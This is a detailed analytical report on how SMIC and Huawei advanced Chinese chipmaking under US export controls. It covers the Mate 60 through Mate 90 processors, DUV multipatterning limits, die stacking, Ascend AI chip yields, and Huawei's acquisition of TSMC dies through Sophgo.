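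BIS also set a threshold for lithography machines but made a mistake with the Rayleigh formula. Fuller (2023), in *Tech War or Phony War?*, explains that the rule covered machines able to print features of 45 nm or smaller but told exporters to calculate this size with a k1 of 0.35. For a DUV immersion machine, that gives 0.35 × 193 / 1.35 = 50 nm, so the rule did not cover it, even though the machine can print features of 38 nm in practice.

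Japan's controls took effect in July 2023 and the Dutch ones in September, but Dutch companies could keep delivering under existing licences until 1 January 2024. Chinese factories used the time to stock up. China imported $5.0 billion of chipmaking machines in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, and most came from the Netherlands and Japan.

The Dutch rule covered DUV machines that could place one layer on top of another to within 1.5 nm, a measure of accuracy called overlay. This left out ASML's 1980Di, a close relative of the machine that TSMC had used for its first 7 nm chips. In October 2023, several weeks after the Mate 60 Pro went on sale, the United States raised the threshold to 2.4 nm, which covered the 1980Di, and claimed control over any lithography machine containing any American technology.

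### Two teardowns

In 2022, TechInsights, an Ottawa firm that takes chips apart and sells the analysis, found SMIC's first 7 nm chip in a bitcoin-mining machine (*SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner*). Mining chips are a good first product for a new process because they don't need dense on-chip memory (SRAM), which is among the hardest things to print.

The chip's "7 nm" label was debatable. Jones noted that its fins were further apart than those in TSMC's 10 nm process, while its gate and wire pitches were the same. But SMIC had made its standard cells, the ready-made blocks from which designers assemble a circuit, only six wire tracks tall, compared with 8.25 in TSMC's process. The shorter cells fit more transistors into the same area, giving the densest logic 89 million transistors per square millimetre, very close to the first 7 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung.

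Jones called SMIC's process 7 nm "class", which seems fair. Jones also suspected that SMIC had kept the gates far apart because it was struggling to get enough performance from the transistors. *SMIC shipping 7nm ICs* (Manners, 2022) reported that TechInsights at first thought the process looked like a close copy of TSMC's. Jones accepted that SMIC might have borrowed elements but found too many differences to call it a copy.

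A teardown reveals the materials, shapes and dimensions inside a chip, but it can't identify the machines that made it, as Abt notes in *SMIC's Next Generation Process* on TechInsights' website. That makes another TechInsights headline, *Comparison confirms that SMIC reaches 7nm without access to western equipment*, hard to defend. CSIS found that no 7 nm factory anywhere runs without American technology. Industry experts told CSIS that Chinese toolmakers together could supply less than 10% of the types of advanced equipment such a factory needs.

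The Mate 60 Pro reached TechInsights in Ottawa less than a week after it went on sale, according to Hutcheson's *Huawei Strikes Back*. The team stripped off the chip's packaging and recognised features on the die as SMIC's. They then measured the spacing of its gates, fins and lowest layers of wire. The dimensions were too small for SMIC's 14 nm process and too large for a 5 nm one, so TechInsights concluded in early September that the chip was made with N+2, SMIC's second-generation 7 nm process. Its cells were shorter and smaller than those of N+1, the first generation.

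The Kirin 9000S die measured 107 square millimetres, only 2% more than TSMC's 5 nm Kirin 9000. It most likely contained fewer transistors, since the 5 nm process packs them more tightly. But *SMIC 7nm N+2 in Huawei Mate 60 Pro* describes a complete phone processor with dense on-chip memory, the first that TechInsights had found from a Chinese factory at the 7 nm level made without EUV. Hutcheson put it two to two-and-a-half generations behind Apple's and Samsung's chips.

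### The argument over the phone

Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro while Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, was visiting China, and Chinese state media declared that American "extreme suppression" had failed. Patel and colleagues also declared the sanctions a failure, but because they thought the controls were so weak that SMIC could use effectively the same machines TSMC and Intel had used for their 7 nm processes.

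They found the Kirin 9000S roughly equal in performance to the American firm Qualcomm's top phone chips from one to two years earlier. It also shared a small processor core, the Arm A510, with a Qualcomm chip that Samsung had made on a 4 nm process, which allows a fairly direct comparison of the two factories. The core's speed and power use were about the same on both chips. That is impressive for SMIC, although Samsung's process was weak and had poor yields.

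Patel and colleagues had weaker evidence on yield. Sources in China told them that N+2 had about 0.14 defects per square centimetre, roughly twice as many as TSMC's 5 nm and 6 nm processes. At that rate, about 86% of dies the size of the Kirin 9000S would be free of defects. The transistors also looked clean in TechInsights' images, and different phones performed similarly. Patel and colleagues acknowledged that none of this evidence was conclusive.

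Industry sources told CSIS that the yield was roughly 50%. The two figures may be compatible, because a die without defects can still be too slow or too power-hungry to sell, and Patel and colleagues had no data on how often that happened.

They also predicted that SMIC would have a true 5 nm chip in 2025 or 2026 and said that densities above 130 million transistors per square millimetre were possible without EUV. SMIC's N+3 process reached phones in that period, but its density was 113 million.

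Fuller thought the controls were porous but could have worked if officials had applied them strictly. A source close to American toolmakers told Fuller that BIS was widely approving licences with little regard for its own technical standards. SMIC also ordered machines for its older factories that only its advanced Shanghai factory could plausibly use. It got spare parts through other companies, some of them probably SMIC subsidiaries. One of these companies had premises next to SMIC's Beijing factory.

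Licensing figures support part of this account. *China's Chip Industry* (Harjani, 2023) gives approval rates of 94% in 2020, 88% in 2021 and 70% in 2022 for American companies seeking licences to deal with firms on the Entity List.

The evidence on diversion is mostly anonymous and contradictory. One industry source told CSIS that diversion of American parts and materials was "rampant" even after October 2022. Others said that rumours about whole machines were false and that only third parties had diverted parts. Huawei probably also used pirated American design software, since its own tools had only just reached 14 nm, but this too is an inference from the dates.

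Fuller goes too far in calling the phone's chip a direct result of loose licensing after October 2022, since SMIC could already make 7 nm chips by then. CSIS thinks that in 2021 SMIC lacked experience with the machines it already owned, which no export rule could take away. The phone is much better evidence against the 2020 listing, whose stated purpose was to keep SMIC from making chips at 10 nm and below. Loose licensing after 2022 matters more for how many chips SMIC could make later.

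After the phone's launch, Peter Wennink, then chief executive of ASML, which stood to lose sales from the controls, repeated the argument that they push China to innovate. The Noahpinion blog post *Who's afraid of the Huawei Mate 60 Pro?* replied that China was unlikely to lobby so hard against controls that helped it. But a government can oppose a policy that hurts its companies now even if it strengthens them later. The post's stronger argument is that China was already committed to making its own chips, so lifting the controls in 2023 would not have sent its companies back to Qualcomm.

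On 19 September Raimondo defended the Biden administration's sanctions, saying there was "no evidence" that China could make 7 nm chips at scale. An analysis from CSIS reached the same conclusion, citing low yields and the wear on machines that must expose the same layer several times. It predicted that the Kirin 9000S might go into only a small fraction of Huawei's phones.

CSIS's other figures provide a rough check on this. One industry source put the combined capacity of SN1 and SN2 at 35,000 wafers a month, with about a third going to 7 nm chips, or about 140,000 7 nm wafers a year. At 550 processors per wafer and a yield of 50%, SMIC could make about 38 million working processors a year. At the most pessimistic yield, 15%, it could make fewer than 12 million.

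Huawei expected to sell about 60 million phones in 2024, most or all of them with SMIC processors. At a 50% yield, SMIC would have needed about 18,000 wafers a month to supply them. That was plausible, because industry sources expected its SN1 and SN2 plants to reach a combined 50,000 by the end of the year. Raimondo was right if "at scale" meant anything like TSMC's 100,000 wafers a month or Huawei's phone sales before the sanctions. If it meant enough processors to bring Huawei back into the 5G phone market, the evidence was already against her claim.

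High costs were not much of an obstacle either. CSIS calculated that SMIC's entire 7 nm output, at 35,000 wafers a month, would cost $4.2 billion a year if SMIC charged the roughly $10,000 a wafer that TSMC had charged Apple. SMIC's real prices may have been higher, but according to Harjani, the Chinese government was then planning a new chip fund of about $41 billion.

By April 2024 Raimondo was defending the controls on different grounds. She told CBS News that they were working because Huawei's chip was "years behind" American ones (quoted in Manners, 2024, *Huawei Mate 60 Pro processor made on SMIC 7nm N+2 process*). This claim was easier to support, because TSMC and Samsung were already making 3 nm chips.

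The claim about scale now looks weak. A later SemiAnalysis estimate, which the firm calls conservative, put SMIC's capacity for processes of 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. TSMC still once devoted far more capacity than that to its 7 nm process alone.

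## SMIC's processes after 2023 and the search for Chinese lithography

In the three years after the Mate 60 Pro, SMIC brought one new process, N+3, into mass production. It is denser than N+2, but SMIC still prints it with DUV machines, and each further improvement takes more work. Huawei has therefore begun stacking dies, while Chinese toolmakers try to build the lithography machines that China can't buy.

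### Four phones and one new process

Huawei doesn't disclose how its phone processors are made, so the evidence comes from people who cut the chips open. The Pura 70 phones of April 2024 had a new processor, the Kirin 9010, but SMIC made it on N+2, according to the SemiAnalysis teardown report *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026).

The Mate 70, which came out in November 2024, had been rumoured to have a 5 nm chip. TechInsights took one apart and found the Kirin 9020, another N+2 chip (Savov and Wu, 2024, *Huawei’s new Mate 70 phone shows its chip advances are stalling*). Huawei had rearranged the circuits and enlarged the die to get more out of the same process. Alexandra Noguera, an analyst at TechInsights, said the chip would still be slower and use more power than a 2019 design on TSMC's EUV version of 7 nm.

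SMIC's N+3 process first appeared in Huawei's Mate 80 in November 2025. According to TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025), measurements of the phone's Kirin 9030 processor showed that N+3 was a scaled-down version of SMIC's 7 nm technology, well short of TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes.

Huawei launched the Mate 90 series on 1 October 2026. The standard model reuses the Kirin 9030 and the Pro has a Kirin 9035, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝*, 2026). Only the Pro Max and a luxury edition have the Kirin 9050 Pro, which consists of two stacked dies. The video channel Geekerwan had a lab slice the chip open and concluded that one die was made on SMIC's N+3 process and the other on N+2, according to Bùi's *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*. Neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed which processes were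 used.

The last column of the table gives the years since TSMC began mass-producing a process of similar density, either its first 7 nm process in 2018 or its N6 process in 2020.

| Phone | Launch | Processor | SMIC process | Years behind TSMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mate 60 Pro | August 2023 | Kirin 9000S | N+2 | 5 |
| Pura 70 | April 2024 | Kirin 9010 | N+2 | 6 |
| Mate 70 | November 2024 | Kirin 9020 | N+2 | 6 |
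| Mate 80 | November 2025 | Kirin 9030 | N+3 | 5 |
| Mate 90 Pro Max | October 2026 | Kirin 9050 Pro | N+3 and N+2 | 6 |

SMIC's gap with TSMC grows by a year for every year that SMIC stays on the same process, and shrinks when SMIC introduces a new one. The gap has not closed over the whole period. Savov and Wu put it at about five years for the Mate 70, which is consistent with counting from TSMC's second 7 nm process in 2019.

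Huawei does better when finished chips are compared. The research firm Bernstein estimated that the Kirin 9050 Pro is about three years behind Apple's phone chips, down from about four years for the previous generation, according to 凤凰网. This estimate reflects Huawei's design work as well as SMIC's manufacturing.

### How dense N+3 is

Ahmad and Wagner compared the Kirin 9030 with the Helio G99, a cheap phone chip that TSMC makes on N6 for MediaTek. They measured transistor density with a standard weighted average of two common circuits, a small logic gate (60%) and a larger circuit that stores one bit (40%). SMIC's N+3 had 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre and N6 had 107.7 million. TSMC uses EUV for N6, so SMIC matched its density with less advanced machines.

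SMIC did this partly by making the layout more compact. It cut each transistor to two fins, as TSMC does in the dense version of N6, and placed the gate contact directly above the working part of the transistor, which TSMC does not do on N6. The contact then no longer needs its own strip of silicon, so the cell can be shorter.

Ahmad and Wagner found a much bigger gap in efficiency. Apple's low-power processor core does 20% more integer work than the Kirin 9030's fastest core and draws 1 watt instead of 4.5, so it does more than five times as much work per unit of energy. SMIC's process accounts for only part of this gap, because Huawei's core designs are also a few generations old. Overall, the Kirin 9030 performs about as well as the best Android phones of three years earlier.

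TSMC has also moved on from N6. Its N3P process fits 224 million transistors in a square millimetre, twice as many as SMIC's N+3. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep roughly this lead through 2030, with a 1.6 nm-class process by 2028 and a 1.4 nm-class one in 2029.

### Why each DUV step is harder

Density depends mainly on the height of the standard cells and the distance between gates. Ahmad and Wagner measured both on N+3 and estimated how far SMIC could shrink them on two later processes. The N+2 figures in the table follow from their measurements.

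| Process | Cell height | Gate pitch | Million transistors per mm² | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N+2 | 252 nm | 63 nm | about 93 | |
| N+3 | 228 nm | 57 nm | 113 | 22% |
| N+4 (estimate) | 198 nm | 54 nm | 138 | 22% |
| N+5 (estimate) | 170 nm | 53 nm | 164 | 19% |

The gain from each step hardly falls in these estimates, but the work needed for it rises steeply. Double patterning can't go much below 40 nm, which was the spacing of the finest wires on N+2. The finest wires on N+3 are 32.5 nm apart and need quadruple patterning. The next two layers, at 38 and 40 nm, are at the limit of double patterning.

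N+4 would probably push both of those layers past the limit, to 36 nm and about 35 nm. SMIC would then need quadruple patterning on three wire layers instead of one. It could avoid this on one of the layers by spacing the wires more widely, but designers would have less room to route signals.

N+5 would need a bigger change, with SMIC thinning the wafer, turning it over and delivering power from the back to leave more room for signal wires on the front. Ahmad and Wagner think this would bring SMIC close to the density of one version of Intel's 18A process, but at a much higher cost. SMIC has not published a plan for either process. Epoch AI also expects N+4 to add about 20%, though that figure may draw on the same estimate.

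SMIC also can't repeat part of its gain from N+2 to N+3. N+2's on-chip memory cells were unusually large for a 7 nm process, so some of their 19% shrink on N+3 was SMIC catching up with what its rivals had already done.

Extra steps are a particular problem for SMIC because it can't freely buy more lithography machines. If N+3 needs 60 passes through a DUV machine per wafer and N+4 needs 75, a machine that could process 2,000 N+3 wafers a month could process only 1,600 N+4 wafers. Each wafer would hold 22% more transistors, but the machine would produce about 2% fewer transistors a month. The N+4 chips would probably be faster and more efficient, but moving to a denser process would not by itself give SMIC more computing power from its machines.

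If each new process raises density by 20%, SMIC would need about four more processes after N+3 to match the density of TSMC's N3P. The first N+3 phone came out 27 months after the first N+2 phone, and Epoch AI thinks Huawei's first AI chip on N+4 will probably be the Ascend 970, due in late 2028.

### Stacking dies instead of shrinking transistors

In May 2026, He Tingbo, who runs Huawei's chip business, told a conference in Shanghai that the industry should aim to reduce the time signals take to travel rather than the size of transistors. Huawei (2026) expects its best chips to reach the density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031 with this approach.

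Its main technique, LogicFolding, splits a circuit between two dies and bonds them face to face, joining the copper pads on one directly to those on the other. Silicon Semiconductor's *Huawei outlines “τ Scaling” vision for the post-Moore semiconductor era* (2026) gives the pad spacing as less than 2 micrometres. Signals can take a short vertical path between the dies instead of a long wire across one die. Long wires also need amplifiers, called buffers, so shorter wires save power and space as well as time.

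The Kirin 9050 Pro is the first chip to use the technique. By Huawei's figures, its density rose 54%, from 155 million to 238 million transistors per square millimetre. Its top clock speed rose by about 13%, and its main processor cores used 41% less power for the same performance. A paper by He reported power savings of 58% for graphics and 66% for the part of the chip that runs AI models.

These are Huawei's own measurements, and some of the savings may have other causes. For example, Huawei also doubled the number of graphics units, which can then do the same work at a lower speed and voltage. That saves power even in a flat chip.

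The density figure is even less comparable with other companies' figures, because Huawei counts the transistors on both dies but divides by the area of only one. The 238 million figure averages 119 million per layer, which is lower than the 155 million of the previous, single-layer chip, partly because the second die uses the older N+2 process. About 80,000 vertical connections to the base of the package also take up around 8% of the lower die's usable area, by Geekerwan's count.

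Huawei's figure of 155 million for the older chip is far above the 113 million that Ahmad and Wagner measured for the process used to make it. When they converted Huawei's roadmap to the standard measure, its 2030 target came to 215 million, slightly below what N3P achieves without stacking. By Huawei's way of counting, a stacked chip that AMD, an American rival of Nvidia, is making in 2026 would reach 460 million, compared with 295 million for Huawei's converted 2031 target.

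How much logic Huawei has stacked is also debatable. Downing (2026), in *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*, points out that the lower die is mostly cache (on-chip memory) and input-output circuits. AMD has sold processors with cache on a separate bonded die for years. Bùi describes Huawei's chip as more closely integrated, with every major block spanning both dies and much denser connections than AMD's. In the chip's fastest core, though, most of the arithmetic circuits are on the upper die and the caches are below them. So far, Huawei has mostly folded memory under logic, which is useful but easier than stacking logic on logic.

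Stacking also uses more silicon. The two dies in the Kirin 9050 Pro measure about 121 square millimetres each, or 241 in total, compared with about 140 for the Kirin 9030. Each phone therefore needs about 70% more silicon, although half of it is made on the older process. Richard Yu, the head of Huawei's consumer business, said before the Mate 90 launch that China's advanced chipmaking capacity "remains very limited" and that Huawei's AI chips draw on the same capacity, according to AsiaOne's *Huawei unveils Mate 90 phones, leans on homegrown chip design* (2026). This may be why Huawei kept the folded chip for its most expensive models.

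### Why AI chips have to wait until 2030

AI chips need the extra density more than phone chips do, but Huawei doesn't plan to fold an AI chip until the Ascend 990, around 2030, according to TrendForce.

One reason is yield. Epoch AI assumes a 70% yield for a phone die of 137 square millimetres. At the same defect rate, only 12% of dies measuring 800 square millimetres, about the largest a factory can print, would work. If both dies in a stack have to work, 49% of the phone stacks would succeed, but fewer than 2% of the large ones would.

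This is close to a worst case. The dies in Huawei's current Ascend 950 measure about 400 square millimetres, for which the same assumptions give a yield of 35% for one die and 12% for a stack. A factory could also test the dies first and bond only the good ones, and machines for this exist. But Epoch AI thinks LogicFolding depends most on bonding whole wafers before cutting them up, which prevents the factory from leaving out bad dies.

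The other big problem is heat. A phone chip draws perhaps 10 watts and an Ascend draws hundreds. In a stack, heat from one die has to escape through or around the other. Power also has to reach both layers, and large dies are more likely to warp. Huawei's results on a phone chip are encouraging, but they don't show that stacking will work at thirty or fifty times the power.

Phones are a sensible place to practise folding because their chips are small and run cool, and because they sell in the tens of millions, which gives engineers a lot of production to learn from. Huawei plans to fold several generations of Kirin chips before using the technique in its Ascend line. TechInsights' *Huawei’s Strategic Assault on Moore’s Law* (2026) raises doubts about heat and design software, and He has acknowledged both problems. Ordinary design software lays out a circuit on a flat surface. Huawei can't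 buy the leading American programs, but researchers at Peking University have announced a prototype tool for folded chips.

Nvidia is likely to stack dies in its AI chips before Huawei does. Its Feynman chips, due in 2028, will reportedly stack dies made on TSMC's 1.6 nm-class process. Epoch AI estimates that two such layers would hold more than 500 million transistors per square millimetre of footprint, nearly four times as many as Huawei's unstacked Ascend chip of the same year.

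US controls have left this route fairly open. Most bonding machines are outside the export rules, although the rules cover some of the equipment that etches and fills the vertical connections. Besi, a leading Dutch maker of bonding machines, made 45% of its sales in China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half of the year. Chinese firms also have decades of experience in packaging chips for foreign companies, and the memory maker YMTC already uses this type of bonding in its products.

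### Chinese lithography machines

Headlines about Chinese lithography often don't distinguish between a prototype, a trial and volume production. A prototype shows that a machine can work. In a trial, a chipmaker runs test wafers on it and reports the faults. Volume production starts when the machine routinely prints chips for sale at a yield the factory can accept.

China's EUV machine was still a prototype when Reuters reported on it in December 2025. A team in a secure laboratory in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had got it to generate EUV light, but it had not yet produced a working chip. The government wanted working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. CSIS says the team reportedly used second-hand parts from older ASML machines. This is a quick way to build one machine, but China would need its own suppliers of mirrors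 and light sources to equip a factory.

Yu confirmed in autumn 2026 that advanced chipmaking in China still relied on DUV and that Chinese manufacturers were "still working towards" EUV, in AsiaOne's paraphrase. Epoch AI thinks Chinese advanced lithography machines are unlikely before 2030.

A Chinese DUV machine was further along by then. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that SMIC was testing an immersion DUV machine from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai start-up. Yuliangsheng has links to SiCarrier, a state-backed toolmaker in Shenzhen that works closely with Huawei. The machine was designed for 28 nm chips, though SMIC could in principle make 7 nm chips with it by using multipatterning. New lithography machines usually need at least a year of adjustment before a factory can rely on them.

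A fully successful Yuliangsheng machine would let SMIC process more wafers and would protect it if foreign suppliers stopped delivering machines and parts. It would not let SMIC print finer features, because it uses the same wavelength of light as ASML's DUV machines. For now, SMIC's advanced production lines almost certainly still depend on foreign machines it bought before the rules tightened, and on spare parts for them. The number of spare parts Chinese factories hold is not public, but it would strongly affect how long those lines could run if supplies stopped.

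The trial also bears on whether the sanctions accelerated Chinese toolmaking. The 2015 government roadmap that Allen cited called for a domestic advanced immersion machine before 2025, and SMIC was still testing one in September 2025, so China was behind its own pre-sanctions schedule. But official targets are a poor guide to what would have happened without sanctions, because China often misses them. It aimed to meet 70% of its chip needs from domestic production by the end of 2025 and reached about 30%.

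### The other tools

Chinese companies are already selling other kinds of chipmaking machines for volume production. Their share of the home market reached 35% in 2025, above the official target of 30%. In etching and thin-film deposition, which multipatterning relies on heavily, they had 40%, according to CSIS. Naura, a large Chinese toolmaker, reportedly supplies 60% of the wafer furnaces on SMIC's 28 nm lines.

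CSIS thinks most of these gains are in equipment for older chips. The government has also reportedly told companies to buy Chinese equipment even when foreign machines are better, so the rising share shows that factories have switched but not that Chinese machines have caught up. The switch still hurts foreign suppliers. American toolmakers told CSIS that their sales in China would have grown much faster if Chinese factories had not been designing out their machines. This is some of the best evidence that the sanctions backfired on the American side, though it comes from companies with a commercial interest in looser rules.

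Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong, another Chinese chipmaker, because the government told it to. Sanctions on SMIC alone will therefore do less than they once would have. But Hua Hong will still need dozens of DUV lithography machines to make these chips in large numbers.

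## Low yields and TSMC dies in the Ascend 910B and 910C

AI chips are harder to make than phone chips because their dies are several times larger, which lowers the yield. SMIC struggled to make the dies for the Ascend 910B and 910C, Huawei's main AI chips of 2024 and 2025. Huawei probably got most of these dies from TSMC through another Chinese company, years after US rules had ended its own orders there.

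### From the 910 to the 910C

Huawei released the first Ascend 910 in 2019, with a main die that TSMC made on a 7 nm process. It sold well in China. The Chinese leadership had told government agencies and many state-owned companies to stop using foreign technology within three years, and Huawei was preparing to supply them, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. The 2020 rules stopped TSMC from making the chip, and Nvidia took over those sales.

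The 910B first appeared in Huawei's documents in October 2022. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that its peak speed in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI was 400 trillion operations per second, up from 320 trillion for the original 910. Half of the increase came from a faster clock and a quarter from an extra arithmetic unit in each core. The last quarter came from Huawei counting operations that it used to leave out.

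A core is a block of circuits that does AI arithmetic, and an AI chip has many identical ones. The 910 had 30 to 32 active cores, depending on the model, and the 910B had only 20 to 25. CSET suggested that either SMIC's yields were so poor that Huawei had to switch off faulty cores, or Huawei had shrunk the die to fit more on each wafer.

Later evidence doesn't fit either explanation well. The 910B's die measures about 665 mm², almost 50% larger than the 910's 456 mm² die. Photographs of the bare silicon, covered in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined*, show that Huawei designed the die with fewer cores. Some of the extra area probably went to on-chip memory, which grew from 32 to 192 megabytes.

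The 910C joins two 910B dies in one package. Huawei's documents at first listed 50 cores for the top model but later listed only 24, the same as a single 910B. CSET thought the change might be a sign of manufacturing trouble. The 910Cs that Huawei sold in 2025 did have two dies. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek reportedly found that a 910C had about 60% of an Nvidia H100's performance when running a trained model, and that it was unattractive for training new ones.

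### How yield falls with size

Suppose that defects land at random on a wafer and that a single defect ruins a die. If A is the area of a die and D is the average number of defects per unit of area, an average die has A × D defects. The yield is then:

Y = exp(−A × D)

The formula can convert the yield for one die size into the yield for any other size made on the same process. Epoch AI assumes a yield of 70% for a phone die of 137 mm², or 1.37 cm². Since exp(−0.357) is 0.70, D is 0.357 / 1.37, or 0.26 defects per square centimetre. A 910B die is 6.65 cm², so A × D is 1.73 and the yield is exp(−1.73), or about 18%.

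The table repeats the calculation for four die sizes. The number of dies per wafer comes from a standard approximation that allows for waste at the wafer's round edge. For the 910B, it matches CSIS's count of about 80.

| Die area | Yield | Dies per wafer | Working dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 137 mm² (phone chip) | 70% | 459 | 321 |
| 400 mm² | 35% | 143 | 50 |
| 665 mm² (910B) | 18% | 80 | 14 |
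| 800 mm² | 12% | 65 | 8 |

The wafer produces 23 times as many working phone chips as working 910B dies. Even without defects, it would produce nearly six times as many, because phone chips are smaller. Defects account for the remaining factor of four.

The formula agrees well with figures from TSMC. When Nvidia moved to TSMC's 7 nm process in 2020, about 41.5% of its 826 mm² dies were free of defects, according to CSIS, while Apple's A12 phone chip, at about 83 mm², had a yield above 90% at roughly the same defect rate. With a density of 0.11 defects per square centimetre, the formula gives yields of 41% for Nvidia's die and 91% for Apple's.

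The formula still underestimates the yield of large dies. Real defects tend to cluster, which leaves more dies untouched than random scattering would. A defect in one core also doesn't have to ruin an AI chip, because the designer can switch that core off and sell the chip as a cheaper model. CSET counted at least four models of the 910B. One of them, the 910B3, had 20 active cores and a peak of 313 trillion operations per second, about a fifth below the top model's. But CSIS's sources said that Huawei's customers, unlike Nvidia's, had little interest in the weaker versions, so selling them probably saves fewer dies for Huawei than for Nvidia.

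Die size also explains the design of the Ascend 950, Huawei's main AI chip of 2026. It has two dies of about 400 mm², while the 910C had two of about 665 mm². At the defect rate in the table, a wafer gives enough working dies for 7 of the 910C or 25 of the 950. Each 950 contains 40% less logic silicon than a 910C, but a wafer of 950 dies gives about twice as much working silicon as a wafer of 910C dies.

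Making a chip from two 400 mm² dies is also better than making it from one 800 mm² die, because each defect spoils half as much silicon. A wafer gives 25 working chips with the two-die design, compared with 8 with the single die. The advantage disappears if the factory joins the dies without testing them first.

Epoch AI thinks yield is the likely reason for the switch to smaller dies, since the 950 relies much more on SMIC than the 910C did. But SMIC makes the smaller dies on N+3, which is newer than the N+2 process it used for the 910B and may well have a higher defect rate. Packaging, which joins the dies and memory, also fails quite often. CSIS's sources said in early 2025 that only about 75% of 910Cs survived it, and each failure can waste two good dies along with scarce memory.

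### Reported yields

Every reported yield for the Ascend chips comes from unnamed people, and some of the figures have passed through several news reports.

- **2024:** TrendForce put the yield of the 910B at 20% after more than half a year of production, as Asia Financial reported. It blamed frequent equipment failures and a shortage of spare parts and maintenance staff.
- **November 2024:** Reuters reported a yield of about 20% for the 910C. Trivium China's *Huawei plans to push Ascend 910C into mass production in 2025* (2024) added that the 910B was reportedly at 50%.
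- **February 2025:** The Financial Times, citing two people, reported that the yield on Huawei's latest AI chips had doubled in a year to nearly 40%, according to Wccftech's *Huawei Ascend 910C chip reportedly achieves yield rates equal to NVIDIA H100*. Huawei was aiming for 60%.
- **March 2025:** CSIS's industry sources said that the Financial Times was wrong and that the yield was still 20%, or about 16 fully working dies per wafer.
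- **September 2025:** SemiAnalysis called SMIC's 7 nm yields poor, especially for large dies, but published no number.

The two figures from November 2024 are hard to reconcile, because the 910C uses the same die as the 910B. The 50% may be the share of dies that worked, and the 20% the share of finished chips that worked. If half of the dies worked and the factory paired them untested, a quarter of the pairs would have two good dies. If packaging then ruined a quarter of those pairs, about 19% of the chips would work. But Huawei had good reason to test the dies first, so the closeness to 20% may be a coincidence.

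CSIS suggested that the Financial Times' sources had counted chips that worked at reduced performance, in which case both the 20% and the 40% figures could be correct. Counting such chips is a common source of confusion about AI chip yields.

As a rough check, the formula converts a 40% yield on a 910B die to 0.14 defects per square centimetre, and a 20% yield to 0.24. Sources in China gave SemiAnalysis the lower density for N+2 in 2023, when it called the yield on Huawei's phone chip good. That density would also put SMIC close to where TSMC was with Nvidia's chip in 2020. But CSIS reports a yield of 50–70% for SMIC's phone chips. Even 70% on a die of 107 mm², the size of the Kirin 9000S, would imply only about 11% for the 910B.

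CSIS's 20% is the more believable figure for fully working dies in early 2025. Its source separated good dies from degraded ones, and CSIS also explained why the yield was low. SMIC had enough lithography machines for 85,000 wafers a month across its two advanced Shanghai factories but was making only about 20,000 at 7 nm, because it was short of American tools for etching, deposition, inspection and measurement. Without enough inspection tools, engineers take longer to find the causes of defects, and low production slows them further by giving them fewer batches to learn from.

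This shortage has probably eased. According to CSIS, SMIC's SN2 factory obtained American tools from a Huawei plant in Dongguan and from two other Chinese companies, SiEn and Pensun, in a deal completed in early 2025. SiEn and Pensun had told their American suppliers that they would use the tools only for chips less advanced than 14 nm. Moving the tools to SN2 would have required new licences, but SMIC was already breaking the rules by making 7 nm chips with American equipment. Yields have most likely risen since then, though nobody has published a reliable figure for 2026.

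Low yields hurt Huawei more by limiting its output than by raising its costs. If SMIC charged $10,000 for a wafer, as TSMC once charged Apple, a fully working 910B die would cost about $625 at a yield of 20% and $310 at 40%. For a 910C, which uses two dies, the difference is about $630, while Epoch AI assumes a price of around $20,000 for the newer 950DT. Yet Tsai and Li of the Taiwanese trade paper DigiTimes, citing the Financial Times, reported that the Ascend production line became profitable only when the yield reached 40%, which is surprising given how small that difference is. SMIC's wafers may cost far more than $10,000, or the calculation may have included development and other costs.

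Estimates of SMIC's yield from this period are too high if they were based on the number of Ascend chips Huawei delivered, because many of the dies came from TSMC in Taiwan.

### The Sophgo orders

Sophgo is a Chinese chip designer linked to Bitmain, which makes bitcoin-mining machines. In 2023 and 2024 it ordered large numbers of 7 nm wafers from TSMC as if they were for its own products, and the dies ended up with Huawei, according to a letter from the chairman of the US House Select Committee on China (2026). TSMC could not legally make chips for Huawei, but it could make them for other Chinese designers if the chips stayed below the American limits on computing power. A customer could get around both restrictions by lying about the design and the final buyer.

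The scheme came to light in October 2024, when TechInsights took apart a 910B and found a die made by TSMC. TSMC replied that it had not shipped anything to Huawei since mid-September 2020, according to heise online's *Surprise*. That was probably true of direct shipments. Huawei said it had "never launched the 910B chip", according to BNN Bloomberg's *Huawei Technologies latest AI processors were made by TSMC* (2024), although Chinese internet companies such as Baidu had reportedly been buying it. Sophgo denied any direct or indirect business with Huawei, according to TrendForce.

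TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo. In November the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop sending China any chips of 7 nm or better that could be used for AI, according to Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025). In January 2025 the United States put Sophgo and 15 other companies in China and Singapore on the Entity List for supporting the development of advanced computing chips (Federal Register, 2025).

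*Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) estimated that Huawei had bought about $500 million of wafers through Sophgo and received 2.9 million dies. Government officials told CSIS the number was more than 2 million.

The higher estimate of 2.9 million dies is at least consistent with the $500 million price. At $10,000 a wafer, that buys 50,000 wafers, which have room for 4 million dies of this size. TSMC would have needed a yield of 72% to get 2.9 million dies from them, which is high but possible on a process it had been running for five years, especially if Huawei accepted dies with a few faulty cores. At 16 good dies per wafer, SMIC would have needed about 181,000 wafers to make as many, or nine months of its entire 7 nm output at the rate of early 2025.

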